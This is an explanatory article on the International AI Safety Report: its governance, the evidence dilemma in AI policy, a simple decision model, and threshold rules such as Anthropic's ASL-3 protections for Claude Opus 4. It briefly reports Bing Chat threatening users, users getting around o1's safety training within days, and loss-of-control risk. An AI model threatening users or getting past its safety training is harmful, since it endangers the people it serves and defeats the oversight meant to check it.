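# How the International AI Safety Report tracks AI risk when evidence is scarce

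## What the International AI Safety Report is and how it is written

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of tasks, such as chatbots and coding agents. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how well the known ways of managing those risks work. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the series. The British government commissioned it and provides much of the staff, and about thirty governments and international bodies nominate experts to advise him. Two full editions have appeared, in January 2025 and February 2026, along with an interim report in 2024 and two short issues called Key Updates in late 2025.

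The International AI Safety Report is written for policymakers, who must choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late. The report calls this the "evidence dilemma".

### From Bletchley to the 2026 edition

The series originated at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union sent representatives. On 2 November the summit's chair announced, in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), that the participants had agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", the most capable models of the time. Bengio and his team were to summarise the best existing research instead of producing new material, identify questions that needed more work, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

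The original plan was to publish two issues in 2024, one in the second quarter and one in the fourth. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul, and had 75 contributing experts. The full version, known as the 2025 edition, was delayed until January 2025. It had 96 contributing experts and was presented at the Paris summit that February.

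*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was already behind recent developments when it was published, as Bengio acknowledged in a Chair's note placed before the findings. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a model called o3, which did far better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. One was an abstract-reasoning test on which Bengio had until recently thought such a result out of reach. He asked readers to keep in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had advanced since the writing ended.

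By October 2025 the people in charge of the report no longer thought that one report a year was enough. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives the example of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In January these models were a recent development with uncertain implications. Nine months later, millions of people used them daily and this seemed unremarkable.

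The remedy was the Key Update, a short issue published between full editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (2025) covers new capabilities and what they mean for biological risk, cyber security and human oversight of AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025) covers technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk. The web versions maintained by the Australian government, *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025), are dated 15 October and 25 November.

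The 2026 edition followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, and was announced that day in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts for this edition, counting both advisers and writers.

| Issue | Date | Subject | Evidence up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Capabilities, risks and technical mitigation | – |
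| 2025 edition | January 2025 | The same, in full | 5 December 2024 (end of writing) |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Capabilities and their implications for risk | – |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management | – |
| 2026 edition | 3 February 2026 | Capabilities, emerging risks, risk management | Work published before December 2025 |

As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a third Key Update or an announcement of a third edition. The Australian government's pages, last revised on 1 June 2026, still listed two updates. In 2025, the first update came eight to nine months after the full edition, and the same interval after the 2026 edition ended in October. Both full editions were timed for a summit, and the next summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss government's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). A third edition in the first half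 of 2027 would fit this pattern, but that is a guess based on the dates alone.

### Who writes it and who decides

In February 2024, the UK government published guiding principles for the series that named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, as an inspiration. The resemblance is loose, because government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, while the governments' nominees to the AI series advise the Chair, who decides.

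The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) briefly sets out the principles and procedures for writing the report. Bengio, as Chair, has the final say on the scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording. The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by the participating governments and organisations, meets at least twice while a report is in preparation and comments on drafts. If members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat try to reach a consensus, and if that fails, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has a page for such "differing views". The procedures don't give governments the power to delete a sentence or delay publication. Panel members are also to share and promote the findings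 in their own countries, according to the list of nominees in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

These procedures formally cover only the interim report and the 2025 edition, and the government planned to review them before publishing another edition. Little seems to have changed in practice, since Bengio and colleagues describe a panel for the 2026 edition that "provided technical feedback only" and a writing team with full discretion over the text.

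That team has just over 30 members. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are the lead writers, and chapter leads work under them. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, to senior advisers (among them the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu) and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the writers assess. The writers consider the comments and adopt those they find appropriate.

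The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page for the first full edition, states without qualification that neither industry nor government influenced the content. Both commented on the report, and several panel members were serving officials, so the statement can only mean that neither had a vote.

Announcements often describe the report as "backed by 30 countries", or something close to it. Backing means only that a government nominated someone to the panel. According to the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or any of the supporting governments. The 2026 panel had nominees from 29 countries plus the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich economies. The United States is not on that list, though a year earlier its nominee was Saif Khan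 of the Department of Commerce.

Britain also provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute, jointly with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The UK government agreed with the other countries to run the secretariat only until they settled on a long-term international home, and it was still running it when the 2026 edition came out.

The report's 2023 mandate rules out policy recommendations, and its 2024 principles require neutrality on policy. Neither document gives much explanation beyond the aim of a shared scientific understanding that can inform decisions. The reason is probably diplomatic, since China, the EU and the United States regulate AI in very different ways, and their nominees could hardly have advised on a common text that told any of the three what to do. Bengio, the report's Chair, did argue for an international agreement on AI in an interview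 at the 2026 launch (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), but he said he was speaking as a researcher and not as Chair.

### What counts as evidence

The International AI Safety Report synthesises existing research. The UK government accepted at the outset that not all of this research would be peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast, and asked instead for "high-quality" sources without defining the term. Writers must consider technical, scientific and socio-economic evidence, acknowledge its limitations, state where experts agree, and explain their disagreements.

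Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence base is uneven. There is robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cyber security. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the report relies on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Two risks listed side by side in the table of contents may therefore be supported by different kinds of evidence.

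The 2026 edition goes slightly beyond the 2023 plan, which was only to summarise existing research. It also includes forecasts of AI capabilities that the team developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

The evidence cut-off matters more. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, about two months before this edition appeared. That is a short gap for a document of some 220 pages with several rounds of review, but by the end of 2026 its newest evidence was a year old.

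### The narrower scope of 2026

The 2025 edition sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI across society. The 2026 edition keeps these groups but drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, along with the separate sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research. It adds a section on risks to human autonomy, which covers people's growing reliance on AI tools and companion apps.

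Bengio and colleagues call the remaining risks "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These can include risks that are already occurring, such as fraud with AI-generated content. Bengio and colleagues say it is well documented that such fraud occurs, though they lack systematic data on how common or severe it is.

Bengio writes that the change followed extensive consultation, and he and the other authors give two main reasons for it. The first is that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited, so a careful synthesis is most useful there. The second is division of labour, since other bodies look at the broader social effects of AI. They include, in particular, the UN Panel, a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Mila (2026) notes that Bengio also co-chairs that panel.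 The authors also point to the Bletchley Declaration, in which the governments at the first summit singled out safety risks at the frontier of AI, though they recognised fairness and privacy too.

The second reason looks stronger. Thin evidence does not distinguish the dropped topics from the ones that stayed, since the report kept AI-enabled scams, where evidence is also thin. Bengio also does not consider all the dropped topics minor. At the launch of the edition, which has no section on market concentration, he told Transformer that the use of AI to create or preserve monopolies gets less attention than it deserves.

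### How a 2026 section is laid out

Every section on a capability, a risk or a method of risk management has the same parts, so readers can look up one topic without reading the rest. Each section opens with a "key information" box that lists the main findings in a few bullet points. For example, one point in the section on how developers build general-purpose AI is that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

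Another part covers updates since the last edition. For the same section, it reports that improvements increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training and letting it use more computing power when it answers, whereas earlier gains came largely from making models bigger. This part is the most useful for following a risk over time because it gives the authors' view of what has changed. The remaining parts cover evidence gaps, which are questions that lack research, and key challenges for policymakers, which are described without proposed solutions. Bengio introduced both in the 2025 edition to make the text more useful to governments.

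### Indicators, leading signals and observed harms

Following a risk from one edition of the report to the next requires three more terms, which housing can illustrate. An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly by a fixed method to follow something nobody can observe directly. For example, a city's monthly count of permits for new houses is an indicator of demand for housing. A leading signal is a measurement that is expected to change before harm occurs. The permit count is also a leading signal, because builders apply for permits before they hire, so a drop in the count may come some months before layoffs on building sites. An observed harm is damage that has occurred and that someone has recorded, such as those layoffs once they are on the unemployment register.

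Both kinds of measurement can mislead. Permits may fall because the city has raised its fees, and no layoffs follow. If a builder loses work but never registers as unemployed, the harm doesn't appear in the statistics.

One leading signal is an AI model's score on a test of hacking skill, and one observed harm is a data breach in which investigators find that the attackers used AI. The score becomes an indicator only if testers keep measuring it the same way.

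The terms "general-purpose AI", "evidence dilemma", "emerging risk" and "evaluation gap" come from the Report. An evaluation gap is the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in real use. "Indicator", "leading signal" and "observed harm", as defined above, are this reference report's labels. The closest the Report comes to these labels is a contrast in the 2026 edition between risks that are "already materialising, with documented harms" and others that "remain more uncertain".

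## The evidence dilemma: acting early against waiting for proof

In 2025 several AI companies tested new models and could neither prove nor rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies released the models with additional safeguards, so they acted before they had proof. Governments face the same choice, the evidence dilemma, on a larger scale. If a government acts too soon, it may burden developers and users unnecessarily. If it waits for firm evidence, it may get that evidence only when an attack happens.

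### How the wording changed

Bengio set out the dilemma in the 2025 edition, and the 2026 edition reworded it. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel, adopted the term in its preliminary report, citing the 2026 edition.

| Text | If policymakers act early | If they wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 edition | Measures may be "ineffective or unnecessary" | Could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible" |
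| 2026 edition, executive summary | Risk of "entrenching ineffective interventions" | Can "leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts" |
| 2026 edition, introduction | "ineffective or even harmful interventions" | Can leave societies "vulnerable to potential risks" |
| UN Panel, July 2026 | Decisions with "insufficient scientific grounding" | "it might then be too late to intervene" |

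The 2026 edition describes more downsides to acting early than the 2025 edition did. In 2025 the main risk was waste, from measures that fail or that nobody needed. The 2026 edition adds measures that do harm and measures that stay in force even though they don't work. It also describes the risk of waiting more mildly, saying that society may be left vulnerable, where the 2025 edition said that mitigation may become impossible. Read strictly, the 2026 edition is more cautious about early regulation, but it probably wasn't meant to signal so large a change. Its glossary still uses the phrase "ineffective or unnecessary", and the opening of its chapter on risk management mentions only the risk of waiting.

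The change in the stated cause matters more. In the 2025 edition, Bengio attributes the dilemma to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress, and lists the gap between what companies and governments know as a separate problem. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues name that gap as one of two causes of the dilemma, along with the immaturity of the science. Developers publish only part of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up and the results of internal tests. On the 2026 account, governments can therefore remedy part of the dilemma by requiring companies to hand over test results, though they can do little about how fast the science matures.

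The UN Panel presents almost only one side of the dilemma, that policymakers need evidence but may be too late by the time they have it. Neither of its two statements of the dilemma mentions the risk that early rules could be harmful or become entrenched, and the UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* calls it an "evidence challenge". Framed this way, the obvious answer is to act sooner or get evidence faster. The Panel judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" after listing better ways to measure AI, such as tests in live environments and monitoring after release. These would provide evidence sooner, but they would not make a bad early rule less harmful.

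### Collingridge's dilemma and the precautionary principle

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the same problem for technology in general. While a technology is easy to change, nobody can foresee the need to change it, and once the need is apparent, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). Lawyers call the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change the "pacing problem", and according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), it makes Collingridge's dilemma worse.

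The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma but differs in two ways. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, describes Collingridge's trade-off as one between early action, which is easy but uncertain, and later action, which is better informed but harder. In that trade-off, the technology becomes entrenched while society waits. In the executive summary of the report's 2026 edition, the intervention becomes entrenched instead, so early action is no longer the easy option. Collingridge's late reformer can also still make the change, though with great difficulty, whereas the 2025 edition allows that it could become impossible.

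The precautionary principle is a rule for making decisions. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle favors early action, whereas the evidence dilemma is only that acting early and waiting both have drawbacks.

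The people who work on the Report would not all lean the same way. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who argue against the precautionary principle for AI. They hold that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks), because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate, and that policymakers should therefore not commit themselves on the basis of such guesses. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell think that waiting for strong evidence is itself a mistake. Kapoor and Casper were both in the writing group for the 2025 and 2026 editions, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to both. All three could accept a sentence that gives the downsides of acting early and of waiting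 without saying which are worse.

### Three premises and how well they hold

Laid out in steps, the argument for the dilemma needs three premises:

1. AI capabilities change faster than evidence about their effects accumulates.
2. Measures taken on thin evidence can be wrong, and are then hard to undo.
3. Some harms cannot be repaired once they have happened.

Evidence about AI tends to come late. Bengio notes that users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release, and that researchers publicised a reliable method after three weeks. Even when evidence comes quickly, a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best systems improve markedly from month to month, according to Bengio and colleagues.

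But evidence isn't equally slow to arrive for every risk. Economists had data on AI and jobs within about three years of ChatGPT's release, though the data were inconclusive, which was a bigger problem than the delay. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The UN Panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

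Companies' choices also cause some of the delay. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. They think such a report would have helped other researchers considerably. Delays like this result from weak disclosure rules and have little to do with the speed of the technology.

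The evidence is better for the first half of the premise about early measures. For example, some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This threshold was reasonable when governments wrote the rules, but it misses the gains that developers now get from computing power used when a model answers. Bengio and colleagues say that this may make it less effective.

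How hard an early measure is to undo depends a good deal on its legal form, which a government can choose. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An ordinary law is harder to repeal than an executive order. An international agreement is harder still to undo, since it binds each country and can take long negotiations among governments with different priorities. A government can also write an expiry date into a measure.

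The clearest case where harm could be irreparable is the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bengio explains that once the files are public, there is no practical way to withdraw the copies or make sure that every copy gets a safety fix. The release can't be undone, but that doesn't mean it has caused irreversible harm. Many more people can also inspect an open model, find its flaws and publish a repaired version, although this doesn't stop someone from misusing the old one.

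Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it, is irreparable almost by definition. In the 2025 edition, expert opinion on its likelihood ranged from implausible to likely within several years. The harms that nobody could repair often have the least direct evidence. AI-assisted fraud, by contrast, is already well documented, and a bank can refund the victim. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI systems and their environments have properties of complex systems, in which one failure can set off others and produce rare but very large losses.

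Caution can cause irreparable harm too. According to the UN Panel, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and together with a network of follow-up care has saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness. If a badly designed rule had held back that screening for a few years, patients who went blind in the meantime would not have regained their sight when the government corrected the rule. The screening system is not general-purpose AI, but delaying any useful medical system could cause similarly lasting harm.

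The three premises make a dilemma only when they hold for the same risk and the same measure. If a measure is cheap and easy to withdraw, a government loses little by trying it. If people can repair the harm afterwards, it loses little by waiting, and if good evidence is a few months away, it can wait for that. The choice is hard when the measure is expensive or difficult to withdraw, the harm is permanent and the evidence is slow to arrive. There are fewer such cases than the general statement of the dilemma suggests, but they include some of the largest risks in the Report.

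### A simple model

A small calculation helps show what the choice depends on. It does not come from the Report, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a risk is real with probability p and would cause a loss L if nobody acted. A government can act now at cost C, which includes any benefits of AI that the measure delays, and prevent a share r of the loss. Or it can wait for proof, act then at the same cost, and prevent a smaller share s. If the risk isn't real, a government that waits never incurs the cost.

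The expected cost of acting now is C + p(1−r)L. The expected cost of waiting is pC + p(1−s)L. Acting now is the cheaper option when

pL(r−s) > (1−p)C.

The left side is the extra loss that early action prevents, weighted by the chance that the risk is real. The right side is the money wasted on a false alarm, weighted by the chance that the alarm is false. C cancels out when the risk is real because the government pays it whether it acts early or waits.

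Suppose a risk has a one in ten chance of being real (p = 0.1) and would cause a loss of 100, and an early measure would prevent 80% of that loss (r = 0.8). If late action would still prevent 30% (s = 0.3), the government should act now as long as the measure costs less than about 5.6. If late action would prevent 70% (s = 0.7), it should act now only if the measure costs less than about 1.1. The size and likelihood of the harm are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how much of the loss the government can still prevent after the proof comes in. People who argue about AI regulation often leave this out.

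The table gives the highest cost at which acting now is still better, under several changes to the basic case.

| Situation | Late action prevents 30% | Late action prevents 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| The measure costs three times as much later | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| After a false alarm, the government recovers 80% of the cost | 27.8 | 5.6 |
| Proof arrives in time in half the cases where the risk is real | 6.8 | 4.7 |
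| Proof never arrives | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The second row reflects Collingridge's point that change becomes expensive. With these numbers, that matters less than one might expect, because the government has only a one in ten chance of ever having to pay the higher price.

Reversibility matters far more. If the government can withdraw the measure after a false alarm and recover four-fifths of what it would have cost, the acceptable cost rises fivefold. This is the case for what *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise their controls. Collingridge favoured something similar. But to reverse a measure after a false alarm, a government has to find out that the alarm was false, and it can rarely prove that a danger does not exist. Without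 an expiry date or a scheduled review, a measure that is reversible in principle may stay in force because no one has grounds to end it.

If proof never comes, a government that waits for it never acts and bears the whole loss when the risk is real. The condition becomes C < prL, which gives a limit of 8 in both columns. The limit rises more in the column where late action would have prevented 70% of the loss, from 1.1 to 8, because the late action that made waiting attractive never happens. Anyone who advises waiting for proof should therefore be able to say what would count as proof and roughly when it might arrive.

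The model also makes the wording of the two editions more precise. An "unnecessary" measure is a false alarm, which is the case on the right side of the formula. An "ineffective" one has a low r. If the early measure prevents only 40% of the loss because nobody yet understands the problem, the limit in the first column falls from 5.6 to 1.1. If r is no larger than s, there is no reason to act early, however large the loss. A "harmful" measure has side effects that add to C, or it makes the danger worse. "Entrenching" means that the government can't recover its costs after a false alarm. The 2026 wording therefore covers more ways for early action to go wrong, and all of them lower the limit on what is worth spending on it.

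The model's weakness is that its result depends heavily on p, the probability that the risk is real. In the basic case, the limit is about 0.5 if p is 1% and 50 if p is 50%. Experts' estimates for loss of control differ by at least that much, so they could agree on every other number and still recommend opposite policies. Kolt and colleagues describe efforts to govern AI as marked by "deep uncertainty", which in decision theory usually means that people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. The formula cannot settle the matter under those conditions, but it can still show which disagreement leads to the opposing recommendations, and whether a given measure would be justified at any probability that the parties take seriously.

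### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the standard of proof

Casper and colleagues base their case against waiting largely on history. They argue that in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, the industries concerned promoted doubt about the science and said there was not yet enough evidence to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer, arguing against climate measures, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print these quotations next to a 2024 letter in which members of Congress objected to the emphasis on "hypothetical risks" in California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and ask the reader to guess which is which. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on evidence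 and science.

The resemblance is real, but it supports early action less than it seems to, because all the historical examples are dangers that turned out to be real. A fair test would also include cases in which governments acted early against a danger that never appeared, which people tend to forget. Tobacco also isn't quite a case of thin evidence, since the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964, a year before that testimony, that smoking causes lung cancer in men. It does show that interested parties can keep raising the standard of proof after good evidence has come in. This corresponds to the last row of the model's table, where proof never arrives. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, came to see the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

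Casper and colleagues also argue, without relying on claims about anyone's motives, that the existing evidence about AI is not a fair sample of the evidence one would want. Companies choose what to disclose, and harms that are easy to measure get more study than others. For instance, it's fairly easy to find and suppress openly hostile statements about a group in a language model's output, while subtler biases in the model's associations remain. A technology can also have a clean record until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and that record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings. If this is right, the absence of evidence for a risk should lower one's estimate of p only a little.

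They also find a conflict of interest among those who ask for more proof. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), an article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. The article did not disclose that five of the seventeen had ties to companies. The five included a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI firms. The article later gained a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

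The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors ask for strong evidence before *highly committal* policy, which in the model means a large C that the government cannot get back. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules on what developers may build or sell, but they object to postponing rules on how developers go about it, such as a duty to register large models or report incidents. They compare the first kind of rule to a ban on a food ingredient and the second to a nutrition label. If a registration rule catches the wrong company, that company does some unnecessary paperwork, but the government learns what is being built. Policies that produce evidence this way have a low enough C to pass the model's test even when p is low.

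Critics and supporters still disagree about whether reporting rules would remain a small burden on companies. Critics fear that the information companies hand over will lead to restrictions and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to go further, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from knowledge of what it consumes. That reply is sound in principle, but a company deciding whether to support a reporting rule will still weigh the restrictions that might follow. Casper and colleagues also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly promised to do the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. This answers the objection about burden for those three, but less well for a smaller developer that has promised nothing.

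### Should policy rest on studies that fail scrutiny?

Some critics reject the dilemma. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that predictions of imminent artificial general intelligence rest on narrative arguments, improvised models and plain mistakes. It cites the Report's 2025 wording as an example of the claim that policy can do without evidence. The author clarified in January 2026 that "evidence" was meant in the sense used in evidence-based policymaking. On this view, a study with serious errors in its methods is not even weak evidence, so there is no dilemma about whether to act on it.

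Part of this misreads Bengio, who wrote of acting without "a large body of scientific evidence", not without any evidence. The 2025 edition also lists six signs of a high-quality source, including a clear description of methods, an honest account of their limits and a good-faith discussion of objections. Peer review is not on the list. Much research on AI has not failed scrutiny but is too new to have survived years of it.

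The critics have a strong argument that a formula like the one above will justify almost any measure if the imagined loss is big enough, since anyone can find "limited evidence" for almost anything. If the loss is ten times larger and the probability ten times smaller, the limit in the basic case only falls from 5.6 to about 5.1, and repeating the change leaves it at about 5. Someone who can invent the loss freely can therefore make up for any lack of evidence. To prevent this, a risk has to meet a minimum standard before it enters the calculation. There must be a mechanism that outsiders can examine and a finding that they can try to repeat. A preliminary result that meets this standard is at least a good reason to fund a replication, whether or not the replication confirms it.

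Requiring settled science before acting also has a drawback, since it can delay necessary action. A writer for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, compares science to a court, which excludes rumours and impressions even when they would help a juror guess correctly. Scientists are similarly strict about what evidence they admit, so they reach the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, and more slowly than some far-sighted individuals did. The writer's example is Svante Arrhenius, who estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, many decades before there was a consensus on it. Far-sighted individuals are easy to identify afterwards, but at the time they're hard to tell from the many people who are confidently wrong. It's more useful to vary the standard of evidence with the decision, as courts do. A judge needs less evidence to approve a search than to send someone to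 prison. A government can likewise ask for less evidence before it requires a company to report incidents than before it bans a model.

### A dilemma without a recommendation

Another complaint is that the Report describes a hard choice but doesn't tell policymakers how to make it. This is deliberate. In the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that policymakers must themselves choose the appropriate level of "prudence and caution" towards ambiguous risks, and the 2026 edition is also "not prescriptive". This restraint is reasonable because scientists have no special authority over how much money or freedom a country should give up to reduce a danger, and two governments with the same evidence could reasonably choose differently.

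Others have drawn conclusions from the same text. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the 2025 wording at length, then explores transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events as ways to fill the gaps in evidence.

A narrower version of the complaint is stronger. Most of what a policymaker needs in order to choose is factual, such as how much of a harm a given safeguard would prevent if companies adopted it this year, and how much if they adopted it after the first serious incident. Answering would mean estimating r and s, which a scientist could do without recommending anything. Bengio and colleagues write that governments began the series so that institutions could "act in proportion to" the risks' "severity and likelihood", which requires at least rough figures. But they also report that evidence on how well risk management works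 in practice is limited, partly because companies do too little monitoring and incident reporting. For most of the risks in the Report, nobody yet has a sound estimate of what early action would prevent.

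## Rules that tie action to evidence thresholds

A company or government can decide in advance what it will do if particular evidence appears, even without a sound estimate of what early action would prevent. This is called a threshold rule, or if-then commitment. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a developer commits to tightening security, restricting how people can use a model and monitoring that use in real time if it finds that the model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

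### Three ways to loosen the dilemma

In the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that early warning systems and risk management frameworks may reduce the evidence dilemma. Some of these require action when evidence reaches a set threshold, and others require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

An early warning system raises the alarm before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Google, for example, attaches "alert thresholds" to its tests to give itself time to prepare. In the model above, this increases the chance of getting proof while action can still help.

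A threshold rule saves time later because people argue about what to do before the evidence comes in. It also lets them agree on a policy when they disagree about how likely the risk is to be real. Someone who thinks AI-assisted bioweapons are decades away can accept an expensive safeguard that applies only once a model passes a certain test, since they don't expect anyone to pay for it soon.

A simple threshold rule lets a developer go ahead if it has no worrying test results, even if it ran no tests. A requirement to show safety prevents this, because the developer needs evidence that its system is safe before it can go ahead. Developers can meet such a requirement with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear engineers already use safety cases. The Second Key Update reports that several leading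 AI developers now refer to them in their policies, though adoption is limited and experts disagree about whether the method suits general-purpose AI.

### One rule from start to finish

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. It did this under its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which it has revised many times. The policy combines a threshold rule with a duty to show safety, and Anthropic published enough about this case for readers to follow each step in applying the rule.

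The rule starts from a risk scenario. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the scenario is that people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, use a model to obtain or make a CBRN weapon. Anthropic developed the scenario with outside biosecurity experts and keeps the details secret to avoid encouraging attempts. A scenario doesn't trigger any action unless the company has adopted it, so at this step the burden of proof is on whoever thinks a danger is real.

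The developer then designs and pays for the measurement. Anthropic describes its tests in the system card, a document released with the model. The most direct test was a trial of uplift, the extra ability the model gives people. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders at the consulting firm Deloitte gave the control group's plans an average score of 25% and the Opus 4 group's plans 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant still made critical errors.

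| Test | Lines set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (smaller model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable risk up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Concern if the model matches or beats experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |

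Comparing the results with the threshold takes judgement, because Anthropic defines the threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" the people in the scenario, not as a number. Anthropic explained at the launch that, under its policy, stronger protections apply if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. The developer therefore has to show that a model is far enough below the threshold before it can go without those protections.

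The safeguard was a set of filters, separate AI models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways around the filters and added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's servers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model. The developer has to show that these measures are sufficient. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, argues that the filters and monitoring meet the standard, which Anthropic also wrote.

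The last step is to review whether the safeguards are needed. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. Under this approach, the developer has to establish that a safeguard is unnecessary before dropping it.

### Why three developers acted without proof

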